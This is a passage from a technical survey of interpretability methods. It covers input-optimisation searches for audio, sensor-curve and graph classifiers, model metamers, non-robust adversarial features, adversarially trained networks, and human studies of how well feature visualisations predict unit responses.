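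When the search started from real recordings, the order reversed. The direct results averaged 3.58 and the autoencoder results 2.97, because the autoencoder smoothed the recordings. The direct search left most of the original speech intact, so its high rating doesn't mean its changes revealed anything about the classifier.

### A detector for singing

Mishra and colleagues studied a network that estimates whether someone is singing in a 1.6-second excerpt of music. As a prior, they trained a generator on pop songs to turn 128 random numbers, **z**, into a spectrogram. The search maximises

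*a*(G(**z**)) + λ · log *p*(**z**)

Here G(**z**) is the spectrogram, *a* is the detector's score before the sigmoid, and *p* is the bell-shaped distribution from which **z** was drawn when training the generator. For this distribution, log *p*(**z**) is −‖**z**‖²/2 plus a constant, so the second term keeps **z** close to the codes used in training. The search uses the score before the sigmoid because the probability reached 0 or 1 within a few steps, where the slopes are nearly zero.

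The researchers tried 27 combinations of settings. To choose between them without listening to everything, they compared the responses to 50 generated excerpts with the 50 strongest responses to real ones:

*D* = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages and σ₁ and σ₂ the two standard deviations. The best settings gave 1.65. The worst gave 1,558, with responses of up to 78 and energies about ten times those in real spectrograms.

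This measure detects implausibly strong responses, but it uses only one number per excerpt, so noise tuned to produce the same responses as real songs would get a perfect score of 0. The realism of the results therefore has to come from the generator.

With the best settings, the search raised the score of one excerpt from −0.5 to 5.83, and a search in the opposite direction lowered it to −6.23. The high-scoring excerpts had more harmonics (the evenly spaced frequencies that make up a sung note), little energy below the vocal range and few drum hits, while the low-scoring ones had more bass and stronger drums. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the search captured the concept of singing. Their first listening tests supported this, but they left a larger study for later.

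The harmonics make sense, although a violin produces them too. The missing bass and drums are harder to explain, since singers often perform with both. The detector may use a quiet accompaniment as a spurious cue, or it may subtract the accompaniment to isolate the voice. The generator could also have learned from pop songs that voices and quiet accompaniment go together. Mixing drums into a recording of singing would test this. If the detector's score hardly changed, the generator would be the more likely source of the missing bass and drums.

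### Concept vectors and latents for sound

Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) come closest to making a concept vector audible in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the codes from audio autoencoders, then used linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the resulting latents. The probes predicted pitch correctly 75% to 87% of the time from 66 options, but timbre only 17% to 46% of the time from 20 options.

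To change a sound, the researchers add a multiple of a probe's weights to the latents and decode the result, without any search. In their example, a chord moved towards the note C5 while its other properties stayed largely the same. The programs that measured pitch, loudness and timbre for the training labels can also check these properties in the decoded sound. The paper illustrates such changes but doesn't report how often they reached their target.

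Other concept vectors for music have not been turned into sound. Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025), in *Beyond Genre*, trained vectors for the singer's gender and language in four music models, using data balanced by genre. In one model, MERT, the "female vocals" vector still gave a positive score to far fewer than half of the metal, rock and hip-hop excerpts, although half of the test singers were women. A search for sounds that raise this score might therefore change the genre along with the voice.

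Many researchers avoid synthetic sound and use dataset examples. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (*AudioSAE*, 2026) examined latents from two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, using the real clips that activate them most. They also averaged the spectrograms of such clips, which revealed one latent for the beginning of speech and another for the end. Automatic captions were less reliable. The caption for a latent that responds to the sound "ba" was "a man is speaking".

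Measurements can sometimes support what listeners hear. *AND* (2024) reports that neurons whose descriptions include "loud" respond most strongly to clips with a larger average amplitude. Phonetics provides a similar check for speech. In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020), the best input for a group of neurons that respond to the vowel /AE/ has strong energy near 700 and 1,900 Hz, which matches the vowel's typical resonances. However, the paper leaves out some visualisations because they looked too unnatural to interpret, so the published matches may give too favourable an impression.

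### Curves that nobody can judge by eye

Anyone can see that a picture of a car with five wheels is wrong. A curve of 500 engine readings has no parts that most people could name, and few people know what such curves normally look like, so a smooth curve may seem plausible even if real readings are jagged.

Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, searched for such curves with a classifier trained on FordA, a dataset for detecting faults in car engines. The classifier was right on 95% of the test series. Their method, Sequence Dreaming, starts from a real series and minimises

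(*S*(**x**) − *S*\*)² / *S*\*² + λ₁‖**x**‖ₐᵃ + λ₂ TV(**x**) + λ₃ SM(**x**)

Here *S*(**x**) is the class score and *S*\* is its target. The second term raises each reading to a power *a* of 4 to 6 and adds up the results, which mainly penalises extreme values. TV raises each difference between neighbouring readings to a power of 1 or 2 and adds up the results, and SM is the average absolute difference. With a power of 2, a jump of 2 in a single step adds 4 to TV, while the same rise spread evenly over 20 steps adds only 0.2, so TV mainly penalises sudden jumps. Both rises add the same amount to SM, which penalises movement of any kind. The program also blurs the series, keeps it within set limits and adds noise when the search stalls.

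Instead of judging by eye, the researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the data, taking into account how the variables vary together. Suppose two neighbouring readings each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The pair (1, 1) is at a distance of about 1, but (1, −1) is at about 14, because neighbouring readings almost never move in opposite directions.

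The table gives the distances for the two classes, first for the network's activations and then for the readings themselves:

| Series | Activations | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant training series | 5.18 and 4.61 | 55.5 and 33.9 |
| Earlier frequency-based method | 1.36 and 1.38 | 23,842 and 54.3 |
| Search with penalties in the objective | 3.92 and 3.54 | 18 million and 8 million |
| Sequence Dreaming, aimed at the class centre | 1.63 and 1.32 | 124 million and 56 million |

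The Sequence Dreaming curves produce activations typical of their class, but their readings are nothing like the training data. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the network has learned more abstract patterns. But the search was designed to reach those activations, so the match is weak evidence that the curves are natural. They may be inputs that the network can't distinguish from real ones, like metamers, which researchers design to match the activations of a natural input.

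The huge distances also need careful interpretation. Some combinations of the 500 closely related readings hardly vary, and the formula divides by that tiny variation, so a faint ripple that real engines never produce could be enough to give a distance in the millions. The paper gives the range of distances only for the training series. Calculating it for the 1,320 test series as well would show how large the distance can get for real data that wasn't used to fit the measure.

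The frequency-based method got much closer to the data, particularly for one class. But building a curve from waves tends to make it periodic, so a regular rhythm in the result may come from the method. All these results come from a single dataset and classifier.

### High scores for impossible graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A graph network gives each node a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using those of neighbouring nodes, and combines the final lists into class scores.

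*GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two graphs that a network classified as "non-mutagen" (molecules that don't cause mutations) with a probability of nearly 100%. Almost every node in the first is connected to every other node, and the second is little more than a chain. We learn nothing useful about the class from either. The network can still assign such a high probability because it has learned only to sort real molecules into two classes, and its two probabilities must add up to 100% even for a graph that isn't a molecule.

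A rule from chemistry would exclude the first graph, since a carbon atom forms at most four bonds. Yue and colleagues instead use a statistical filter, which also works for graphs that aren't molecules. They divide the number of edges by the number of nodes and reject any graph whose ratio is more than three standard deviations from the class average. For non-mutagens, the average is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.044, so the filter accepts values from about 0.99 to 1.25. It rejects a chain of 20 atoms, which has 19 edges, or 0.95 per node.

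However, the filter can't replace the chemical rules. For example, a graph of 25 carbon atoms could have one atom bonded to the other 24, and four more bonds among those 24. It would have 28 edges, exactly 1.12 per node, but the rules don't allow a carbon atom to have 24 bonds.

### A generator with a filter

GIN-Graph trains a generator with two goals. Its graphs must get a high score for the target class, and a second network must be unable to tell them from real graphs. As in some searches over text, the Gumbel-softmax method lets gradients pass through the yes-or-no choice of each edge. The results then receive a validation score,

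*v* = ∛(*s* · *p* · *d*)

where *s* is the similarity of the graph's activations to the average for real graphs, *p* is the class probability, and *d* falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of edges per node moves away from the class average. A graph that does badly on any of the three gets a low score.

For a class of artificial graphs that contain a small "house" shape, the ten best graphs from GIN-Graph had an average score of 0.970, compared with 0.119 for an earlier method, GNNInterpreter. For mutagenic molecules, the averages were 0.984 for GIN-Graph and 0.912 for GNNInterpreter. The score somewhat favours GIN-Graph, because its generator learns to imitate real graphs, and graphs that resemble real ones score higher.

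The artificial graphs allow a more independent check. The four classes differ only in the shape attached to a random graph, and removing the shapes cut the network's accuracy from over 99% to almost zero. GIN-Graph produced all four shapes, while GNNInterpreter produced only one. But Yue and colleagues picked the best graphs by inspection, using what they knew about the datasets, and someone who didn't know about the house shape might have picked another graph. The molecules are closer to a case where the person choosing doesn't know what to look for. Two groups of atoms, NO₂ and NH₂, are both strong evidence that a molecule causes mutations, and neither method showed this.

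A correct graph can also get a low validation score. For the class of graphs without closed loops, GIN-Graph's ten best graphs averaged only 0.004, although the researchers describe its best example as acceptable. Graph size may be part of the reason. A connected graph without loops has one fewer edge than nodes. If the real graphs had 20 to 30 nodes, they would average about 0.96 edges per node, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. A correct graph with six nodes would have 0.83 edges per node, about 24 standard deviations below that average.

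### A diffusion model trained on real graphs

*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model as its prior. The method adds and removes edges at random until a real graph has turned into noise, and trains a network to recover the original. To build a graph for a class, it starts from noise and uses this network to generate several clean graphs. It keeps the one to which the classifier gives the highest class probability, adds a little less noise than before, and repeats, typically for at least 50 steps.

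The denoising network learns only from real graphs, and the classifier only selects among the network's proposals. A researcher could therefore replace the classifier with a concept probe without retraining anything. GIN-Graph would need a new generator, because its generator is trained using the class score.

For molecules of six, seven and eight atoms, D4Explainer's graphs reached average class probabilities of 0.83, 0.86 and 0.92, compared with 0.52, 0.82 and 0.88 for an earlier method, XGNN. D4Explainer's graphs were also sparser, with about 0.8 to 1.3 edges per node, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 for XGNN's (converted from the paper's density figures). Yue and colleagues give an average of 1.12 edges per node for non-mutagens, which suggests that D4Explainer's graphs are closer to real molecules, though small molecules naturally differ from large ones. Neither probability nor density shows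 whether every atom has a chemically possible number of bonds.

D4Explainer can also change an existing graph until the classifier's answer changes, which is similar to what concept backpropagation does with a probe. Chen and colleagues illustrate why the prior matters with a network that decides whether a node belongs to a tree or a cycle (a closed loop). An earlier method deleted some of a tree node's edges, and the answer switched to "cycle" although there was no cycle. D4Explainer instead added the edges needed to complete a cycle.

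D4Explainer compares three statistics of these altered graphs with those of real molecules, including how many neighbours the nodes have and how often those neighbours are connected to each other. Its graphs were the closest overall on two of three datasets and second closest on the third. This test did not cover the graphs built from noise, which have no original to keep them realistic. GIN-Graph and D4Explainer use different measures, so their results don't show which produces more realistic graphs.

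### Rules, ears and statistics

Graphs are the easiest of these inputs to check, at least where explicit rules exist. A program can count each atom's bonds and tell with certainty whether a graph contains a cycle. Readers can therefore discard impossible molecules, though a molecule that follows the rules may still be unlike anything in the training data.

*Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (2022) computes concept vectors for a network that reads piano rolls, which are grids showing which notes sound at which time. A synthesiser can play such a grid without estimating phases, and a program could search the notes for a simple accompaniment pattern.

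People can judge whether they hear a word in a recording, provided they aren't told which word to expect and also hear real recordings put through the same conversion. Judging whether a chord or an engine sounds natural takes a more practised ear. Researchers can check most sensor curves only with statistics, each of which can miss whatever it doesn't measure. They should at least choose a statistic that the search didn't optimize, and they should first test it on real data held out of training.

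## Why a perturbed input can satisfy a network and look wrong to people

The engine curves from Sequence Dreaming produced activations typical of their class, although the readings were nothing like real ones. Searches over photographs can produce faint noise, and searches over text can produce gibberish, to which the network responds just as strongly.

One explanation is that the input satisfies the network by accident. Training shapes a network's responses to the inputs it is trained on. Its responses to very different inputs are whatever the trained weights happen to produce, and a search can find inputs where the response is high. The other explanation is that the network also treats natural inputs differently from the way people do. It may use patterns that people can't see, or ignore differences that people consider essential.

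These explanations lead to different predictions. An accidental pattern should not predict the concept in natural data. A separately trained network should respond to it weakly, and searches from different starting points will probably end in different patterns. A pattern that the network uses to detect the concept should predict it in natural data, so other networks are likely to learn the pattern and repeated searches should find it. If the network ignores a feature, nothing in the search makes that feature realistic, so it will vary from one result to the next while the network's response stays the same.

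### Metamers

Metamers show what a network ignores. The term comes from research on colour vision, where different mixtures of light can look identical because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks for images and sound.

They first record the activations A that a natural image or sound produces at one layer. Then they start from random noise and change it step by step to reduce

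‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ holds the activations of the changed noise. The network's weights stay fixed. After 24,000 steps, A′ is usually very close to A. Later layers work only from this layer's output, so their activations nearly match as well, but earlier layers can still differ. Finally, the researchers ask people to name what they see or hear.

The search keeps a metamer only if its activations match the original's more closely than the activations of a million random pairs of training examples match each other. The network must also give the metamer and the original the same label. The search uses no prior, because a prior could hide differences that the network ignores.

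The image experiments used five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger collections. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The sound experiments used two networks trained to recognise words. People heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

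Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original, and people could recognise most of them. People's recognition fell at later layers and was near chance at the last ones, where the sounds and many of the images resembled noise. The networks still recognised these metamers as accurately as the originals. Neither training without labels nor training on pictures altered to make networks rely less on texture solved this problem.

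ResNet50 inevitably loses some information because it reduces 150,528 input numbers to 2,048 activations just before its final layer. Near any input, a very small change in any of at least 148,480 independent directions therefore leaves those activations almost unchanged. People also ignore many differences, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. But the metamers show that the late layers of these networks discard information that people need to recognise the object.

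If a photograph and its metamer have activations A and A′, a probe with weights **v** gives them weighted sums that differ by at most ‖**v**‖ · ‖A − A′‖. So if the activations match closely enough, the metamer, which looks like noise, gets nearly the same "car" score as the photograph, whatever the probe has learned. The probe also reduces all the activations to one number, so more inputs can share a score than can share a full set of activations. A search that ends in noise may have found one of these inputs, so we can't conclude from the noise that the probe is bad.

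Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognise those from late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of sound networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised. Many of the differences a network ignores must therefore be ones that it ignores because of its own peculiarities, not because the task requires it. Ignoring them is in this sense an accident of training, but it is also a real property of the network, so the two explanations overlap.

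People might also have individual peculiarities of this kind, but nobody can compute a person's metamers in the same way, because that would require access to the brain's activations. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead used a program that altered a picture in directions taken from an image network. The program adjusted the alterations according to whether people could tell the result from the original. People were less sensitive to alterations based on the network's low-level features than to those based on its high-level features, which the researchers interpret as a weaker match between people and the network at low levels. Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch at late layers, but the results do not necessarily conflict, because telling two pictures apart is a different task from naming one.

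### Matching several networks at once

If many of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network, an input that matches the activations of several networks should be easier to recognise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching to another network every few steps of the search for such an input, called a metamer. They used groups of convolutional networks and groups of vision transformers, and measured how often networks outside the group gave the metamer the expected class.

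Other networks could still recognise metamers from the convolutional groups, even at late layers, but not those from a group of ordinary transformers. Metamers from transformers trained to resist small malicious changes looked natural, but other networks recognised them poorly. No people took part in these tests, and all the networks had been trained on ImageNet, so their agreement could partly reflect cues learned from the same photographs.

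In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built metamers for six kinds of graph network. They kept the edges fixed, started with random features for each node, and adjusted them to match the original first-layer activations. For a standard graph network on Cora, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, but the network still gave 96% of the nodes the same label. Wider layers, which keep more numbers about each node, reduced this effect.

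When the researchers searched over edges instead, the resulting graphs were almost identical to the originals by their measure, yet only about 80% of the labels matched. They concluded that these networks have no structural metamers. But edges are either present or absent, which makes them harder to search over, so the search may have missed metamers that exist.

They also trained networks on metamers made with other networks and tested them on real data from PubMed, another collection of papers. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 78%, compared with 76% to 78% after training on the original graphs, though the paper describes some of the losses as dramatic. Features that looked quite different from the originals therefore still carried most of the information needed for the task. No people judged the graphs, so we don't know whether an expert would have found them strange.

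### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, usually too faint for people to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. The faint noise that satisfies a probe is the same kind of change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that imperceptible patterns can be useful.

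"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" measures how useful a feature *f* is by the average of *y* · *f*(**x**), where the label *y* is 1 or −1 and *f* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show cars. Each picture contains a visible shape of strength 1 or −1, whose sign matches the label 90% of the time, and a faint pattern of strength 0.01 or −0.01, whose sign matches it 95% of the time. The shape's usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The faint pattern's strength is first divided by 0.01 to give it a variance of 1, and its usefulness is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

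If an adversary can change each strength by up to 0.05, the usefulness of the shape falls to 0.75. For the faint pattern, 0.05 is five times its normal strength, so its usefulness falls to 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. The faint pattern is the better predictor in natural pictures, but a change that nobody would notice can make it predict the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but non-robust. Training that rewards only accuracy does not penalize a network for using them.

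To test whether real photographs contain such features, researchers chose a new class for each training picture, changed the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the set would look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "dog". The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

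| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with a fixed rule is the harder test because, if every cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns from the visible shape will call real cats dogs. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. It must have learned something from the faint changes that also holds for real pictures, which it could not have done if those changes had only exploited accidents in the first network.

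Another of their experiments resembles metamers even more closely. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until its activations just before the final layer matched those of the training picture. The results mostly looked like the unrelated pictures. A network trained on them, with each labeled as the training picture it matched, still did well on ordinary test pictures, even when its design differed from that of the network used to make them.

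Several replies qualify the argument. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and cannot be used to train a good classifier. Some adversarial examples are therefore accidents, and an imperceptible change that fools a network may be either an accident or a pattern that helps predict the class. Gabriel Goh found that visible features can leak into the version of the experiment with random labels and account for a small part of its accuracy. Leakage is less of a problem in the version that assigns labels by a fixed rule, because the visible features there mostly suggest the wrong class.

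Goh also showed that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, visible shape can produce a feature that meets the definition, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that networks trained only on such combinations would have failed on ordinary pictures.

People can sometimes detect the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial pictures. For most of the pictures, their guesses were right well above chance. The paper accepts that the features predict real labels and suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight is less sharp or because we cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture. The causes are still debated. *Adversarial Examples Are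 Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the examples in its title to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has activations, so the features overlap.

The relabelling experiment makes it harder to justify priors in visualisation as simple clean-up. The faint noise that a smoothness penalty removes may be accidental, or it may help the network recognise real cars.

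### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features. At each step, a program looks for the small change to a training picture that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly. In symbols, ordinary training minimises the average loss L(**x**, *y*), and adversarial training minimises the average of

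max L(**x** + **δ**, *y*), over all changes with ‖**δ**‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change allowed. People usually call the resulting network robust.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared a robust ResNet50 with a standard one. They altered photographs or noise to raise a single activation just before the final layer, using no prior. The standard network's images were mostly meaningless or still looked like the starting picture. The robust network's images showed recognisable features, and the same activation produced the same kind of feature from different starting points. These features also appeared in the test photographs that produced the highest activation.

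The researchers could also add a feature such as stripes to an existing photograph by stopping the search as soon as the feature's activation exceeded all the others. Concept backpropagation does something similar with a probe.

When a search changed a starting picture to match all the activations of a target picture, as for a metamer, the robust network's results resembled the target, even when the target came from a class that the network had not seen in training. The search could match the target's activations while staying very close to the starting picture with the standard network, but not with the robust one.

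The two brain sensors from the discussion of filters and patterns help explain the difference. One records the concept plus noise, *c* + *n*, and the other records only the noise, *n*. A probe with weights (1, −*k*) outputs *c* + (1 − *k*)*n*, so *k* = 1 removes the noise. But an adversary who can change the input by a length of ε can move the output by up to ε√(1 + *k*²), which is 1.41ε for *k* = 1 and ε for *k* = 0. Adversarial training therefore favours a smaller *k*, which moves the weights from the filter (1, −1) towards the pattern (1, 0). The probe becomes easier to read because it cancels less noise, but this also makes it less accurate on unaltered data.

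Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with normally distributed features. As ε grows, the direction that changes the classifier's output fastest aligns more closely with the line between the two class averages.

Engstrom and colleagues used the same search on both networks, so the clearer pictures must come from a difference in what the networks had learned. The search used no prior, but adversarial training is itself a prior on what the network learns, as they also say. The pictures are informative for anyone who plans to use the robust network, but someone who wants to understand a standard network already in use can't study a robust one instead and assume that both rely on the same features.

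Robustness doesn't remove spurious cues either. A road under a car is large and easy to see, so training a network to resist faint changes does little to stop it from using the road to recognize cars. An image perturbed to look more like a car to that network would show the road more clearly.

Robustness does not guarantee recognisable metamers either. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers from late layers easier to recognise, but still harder than natural images or sounds. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. A smoothness prior in the search helped less than adversarial training. Among 25 robust image networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

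Training a network not to use faint patterns does not necessarily make it sensitive to everything that people notice. Such training addresses adversarial examples, which exploit something that the network uses but people do not notice. An unrecognisable metamer is a different failure, because it lacks something that people need but the network does not use.

### Telling the explanations apart

How a result looks does not settle which explanation is right. Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to recognise real pictures from changes that looked like faint noise, so a strange-looking result is not necessarily false. The robust transformers' metamers looked natural, but other networks mostly failed to recognise them, so a natural look is not evidence that a result is true, even when the search had no image prior.

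If a search produces a strange picture that gets a strong response from a car probe, a researcher can train another car probe on a second network and give it the same picture. A strong response from the second probe would be evidence that the first response was not an accident of the first network, particularly if the two networks have different designs and training data. A weak response is harder to interpret, because the first network may use a pattern that the second does not use, or ignore a difference that the second detects. Most of the spoken commands that Soomro and colleagues built without a prior failed such a test, but these failures do not show whether the first classifier's peculiarities also affected its answers to real speech.

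When the search is repeated from many starting points, a pattern that appears every time probably matters to the probe, and whatever varies probably does not. But a pattern can also recur because of the network's design. The metamers from Lukas and colleagues' robust convolutional networks contained a repeating checkerboard, which the researchers attribute to the way the networks' layers process overlapping patches. Repeating the search on a network without such layers would test that explanation.

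The most direct test is to measure the pattern in natural photographs and check whether its strength differs between those with and without cars. If the pattern is too faint or complex to measure, the researcher can use the relabelling experiment instead. The researcher would change photographs of cars slightly until the probe's answer is "no car", change the other photographs until its answer is "car", and label each photograph with the probe's new answer. Every visible car in this set would then be labelled "no car". If a new classifier trained on the set were still right clearly more than half the time on ordinary photographs, the faint changes would have to carry real information about cars or about something that accompanies them.

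A researcher can test whether the network ignores a feature by changing that feature in natural photographs, for example by moving a car's wheels to its roof. If the probe's output stays the same for many cars, the strange arrangement in the synthetic picture reflects how the network processes real cars too. If the output drops, the search probably made up for the misplaced wheels with some other feature of the synthetic picture, and comparing the two pictures' activations in earlier layers may show where they diverge.

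## Whether networks process synthetic inputs as they process natural ones

A synthetic picture and a photograph can get the same response from a network for different reasons. Suppose a network's "car" score is the sum of three earlier activations, for wheels, windows and fine texture. A photograph with activations (3, 2, 0) and a picture built from noise with (0, 0, 5) both score 5. The synthetic picture shows that fine texture raises the score, but not how the network recognised the car in the photograph. To find out whether this happens in real networks, we have to compare the activations in the layers before the response.

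### Activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first proved that visualisations can be completely unrelated to how a network processes photographs. They altered a network so that its visualisations showed patterns of their choosing, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Ordinary networks have not been deliberately altered in this way, so the researchers then tested an unaltered one, Inception-V1, an image classifier often used in visualisation research.

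They built synthetic pictures for units in the last layer, because each of these units is meant to respond to one known class. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, they built ten pictures with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. At every layer, they then measured how strongly the activations correlated between two photographs of the same class, between two photographs of different classes, and between a synthetic picture and a photograph of its class.

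The results are scaled so that 0 is the average correlation for photographs of different classes and 1 is the average for photographs of the same class. For example, if these averages were 0.20 and 0.30 at some layer, synthetic pictures with an average correlation of 0.22 would score 0.2.

The synthetic pictures scored about 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a picture built for "cat" produced activations no more like those of cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza did. The score rose in the last third, which is partly to be expected because the search had raised the response of a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture may differ from photographs in fine detail, which affects the early layers, but argue that it should resemble photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts. They conclude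 that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

To check whether any unfamiliar picture would do as badly, the researchers used NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class produced much more similar activations than a synthetic picture and an ImageNet photograph did. However, both pictures in a NINCO pair come from the same collection, whereas the other comparison is between two different kinds of picture. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would be a closer control.

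The score may also depend on where features appear in a picture, as well as which features it contains. The network's largest layer has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 features at each of 112 × 112 positions. ImageNet photographs tend to show their main object near the middle, while synthetic pictures often repeat a motif across the frame, so their activations could correlate weakly even when the pictures contain the same features. Averaging each feature's activations over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much this matters.

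The test covered one network, one visualisation method and only output units. For a concept probe, a researcher could compare perturbed inputs with natural inputs that do and don't have the concept, at every layer up to the probe's. Comparing them only at the probe's layer would not be enough, because metamers match natural inputs there but can still differ from them in earlier layers.

A synthetic picture can mislead even if the network processes it like a natural one at every layer. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, but a viewer couldn't tell from it that the unit ignores the cow.

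### Predicting a function from its maximum

A better search would not necessarily solve the problem. Even if a search always found the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, someone who knew these two inputs and the responses to them might not be able to predict the unit's response to other inputs.

Suppose the responses of two units depend only on *x*, the share of a picture that shows fur. One unit's response is *x*¹⁰ and the other's is 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰. Both responses rise steadily from 0 for a picture without fur to 1 for a picture that is all fur, so a perfect search for the pictures that produce the lowest and highest responses would return the same two for both units. But for a picture that is half fur, the first unit's response is about 0.001 and the second's is about 0.999. The first unit responds strongly only when fur nearly fills the picture, while the second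 responds strongly to a modest amount.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest response gives an error of at most half the range. No other way of using the two extreme inputs can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a neural network or that it always increases. There is also no way of using these inputs that guarantees a correct answer to the easier question of whether the response to a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

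The responses at the two extremes determine those in between if the response is known to be constant or a straight-line function of a single number. A known limit on how fast the response can change also narrows the possibilities. Suppose the response rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1. If it can't change faster than 2 per unit of *x*, it must be at least 0.8 at *x* = 0.9, but it could still be anything from 0 to 1 at *x* = 0.5. With a limit of 1.2, it must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at *x* = 0.5.

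For straight-line functions of several inputs, the extremes are not always enough, and this matters for linear probes. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two probes on these pixels have the outputs

0.9*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1 and 0.1*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ + 0.9

Both outputs reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 in the opposite case. When both pixels are white, the first output is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. The picture that maximizes an output therefore shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the search can help. For example, a penalty on squared length makes the best picture show the relative sizes of the weights, as long as no pixel reaches its limit.

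All these results concern the worst case. For every unit whose behaviour someone predicts correctly from its visualisation, another possible unit has the same visualisation but behaves differently, so the same prediction would be wrong. But training on photographs may rarely produce such units, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does.

### How well people predict a unit's response

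Experiments with people can show how useful visualisations are for existing networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference pictures for one unit of Inception-V1 at a time. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

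In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference pictures and 92% of the time with dataset examples. Without reference pictures, they were close to chance. When they were right, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experience with such networks made no significant difference. With only one reference picture, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic pictures and 73% for dataset examples.

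Geirhos and colleagues suggest that synthetic pictures help people less than natural ones because the network processes them differently. But people may also struggle to recognise anything in a strange picture, even if the network processes it like a photograph. These experiments can't separate the two causes.

Supporters of synthetic pictures claim that these pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. If so, people who have seen them should be good at predicting how covering part of a photograph changes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that activated a unit strongly and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square to make the response as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other.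 Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

Each kind of reference picture was shown to 50 online participants. Participants chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic pictures, and 66% to 67% of the time with dataset examples, a mixture of the two, or dataset examples blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Participants without reference pictures were right 60% of the time, so the pictures added only 6 or 7 percentage points. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible, without using reference pictures, would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

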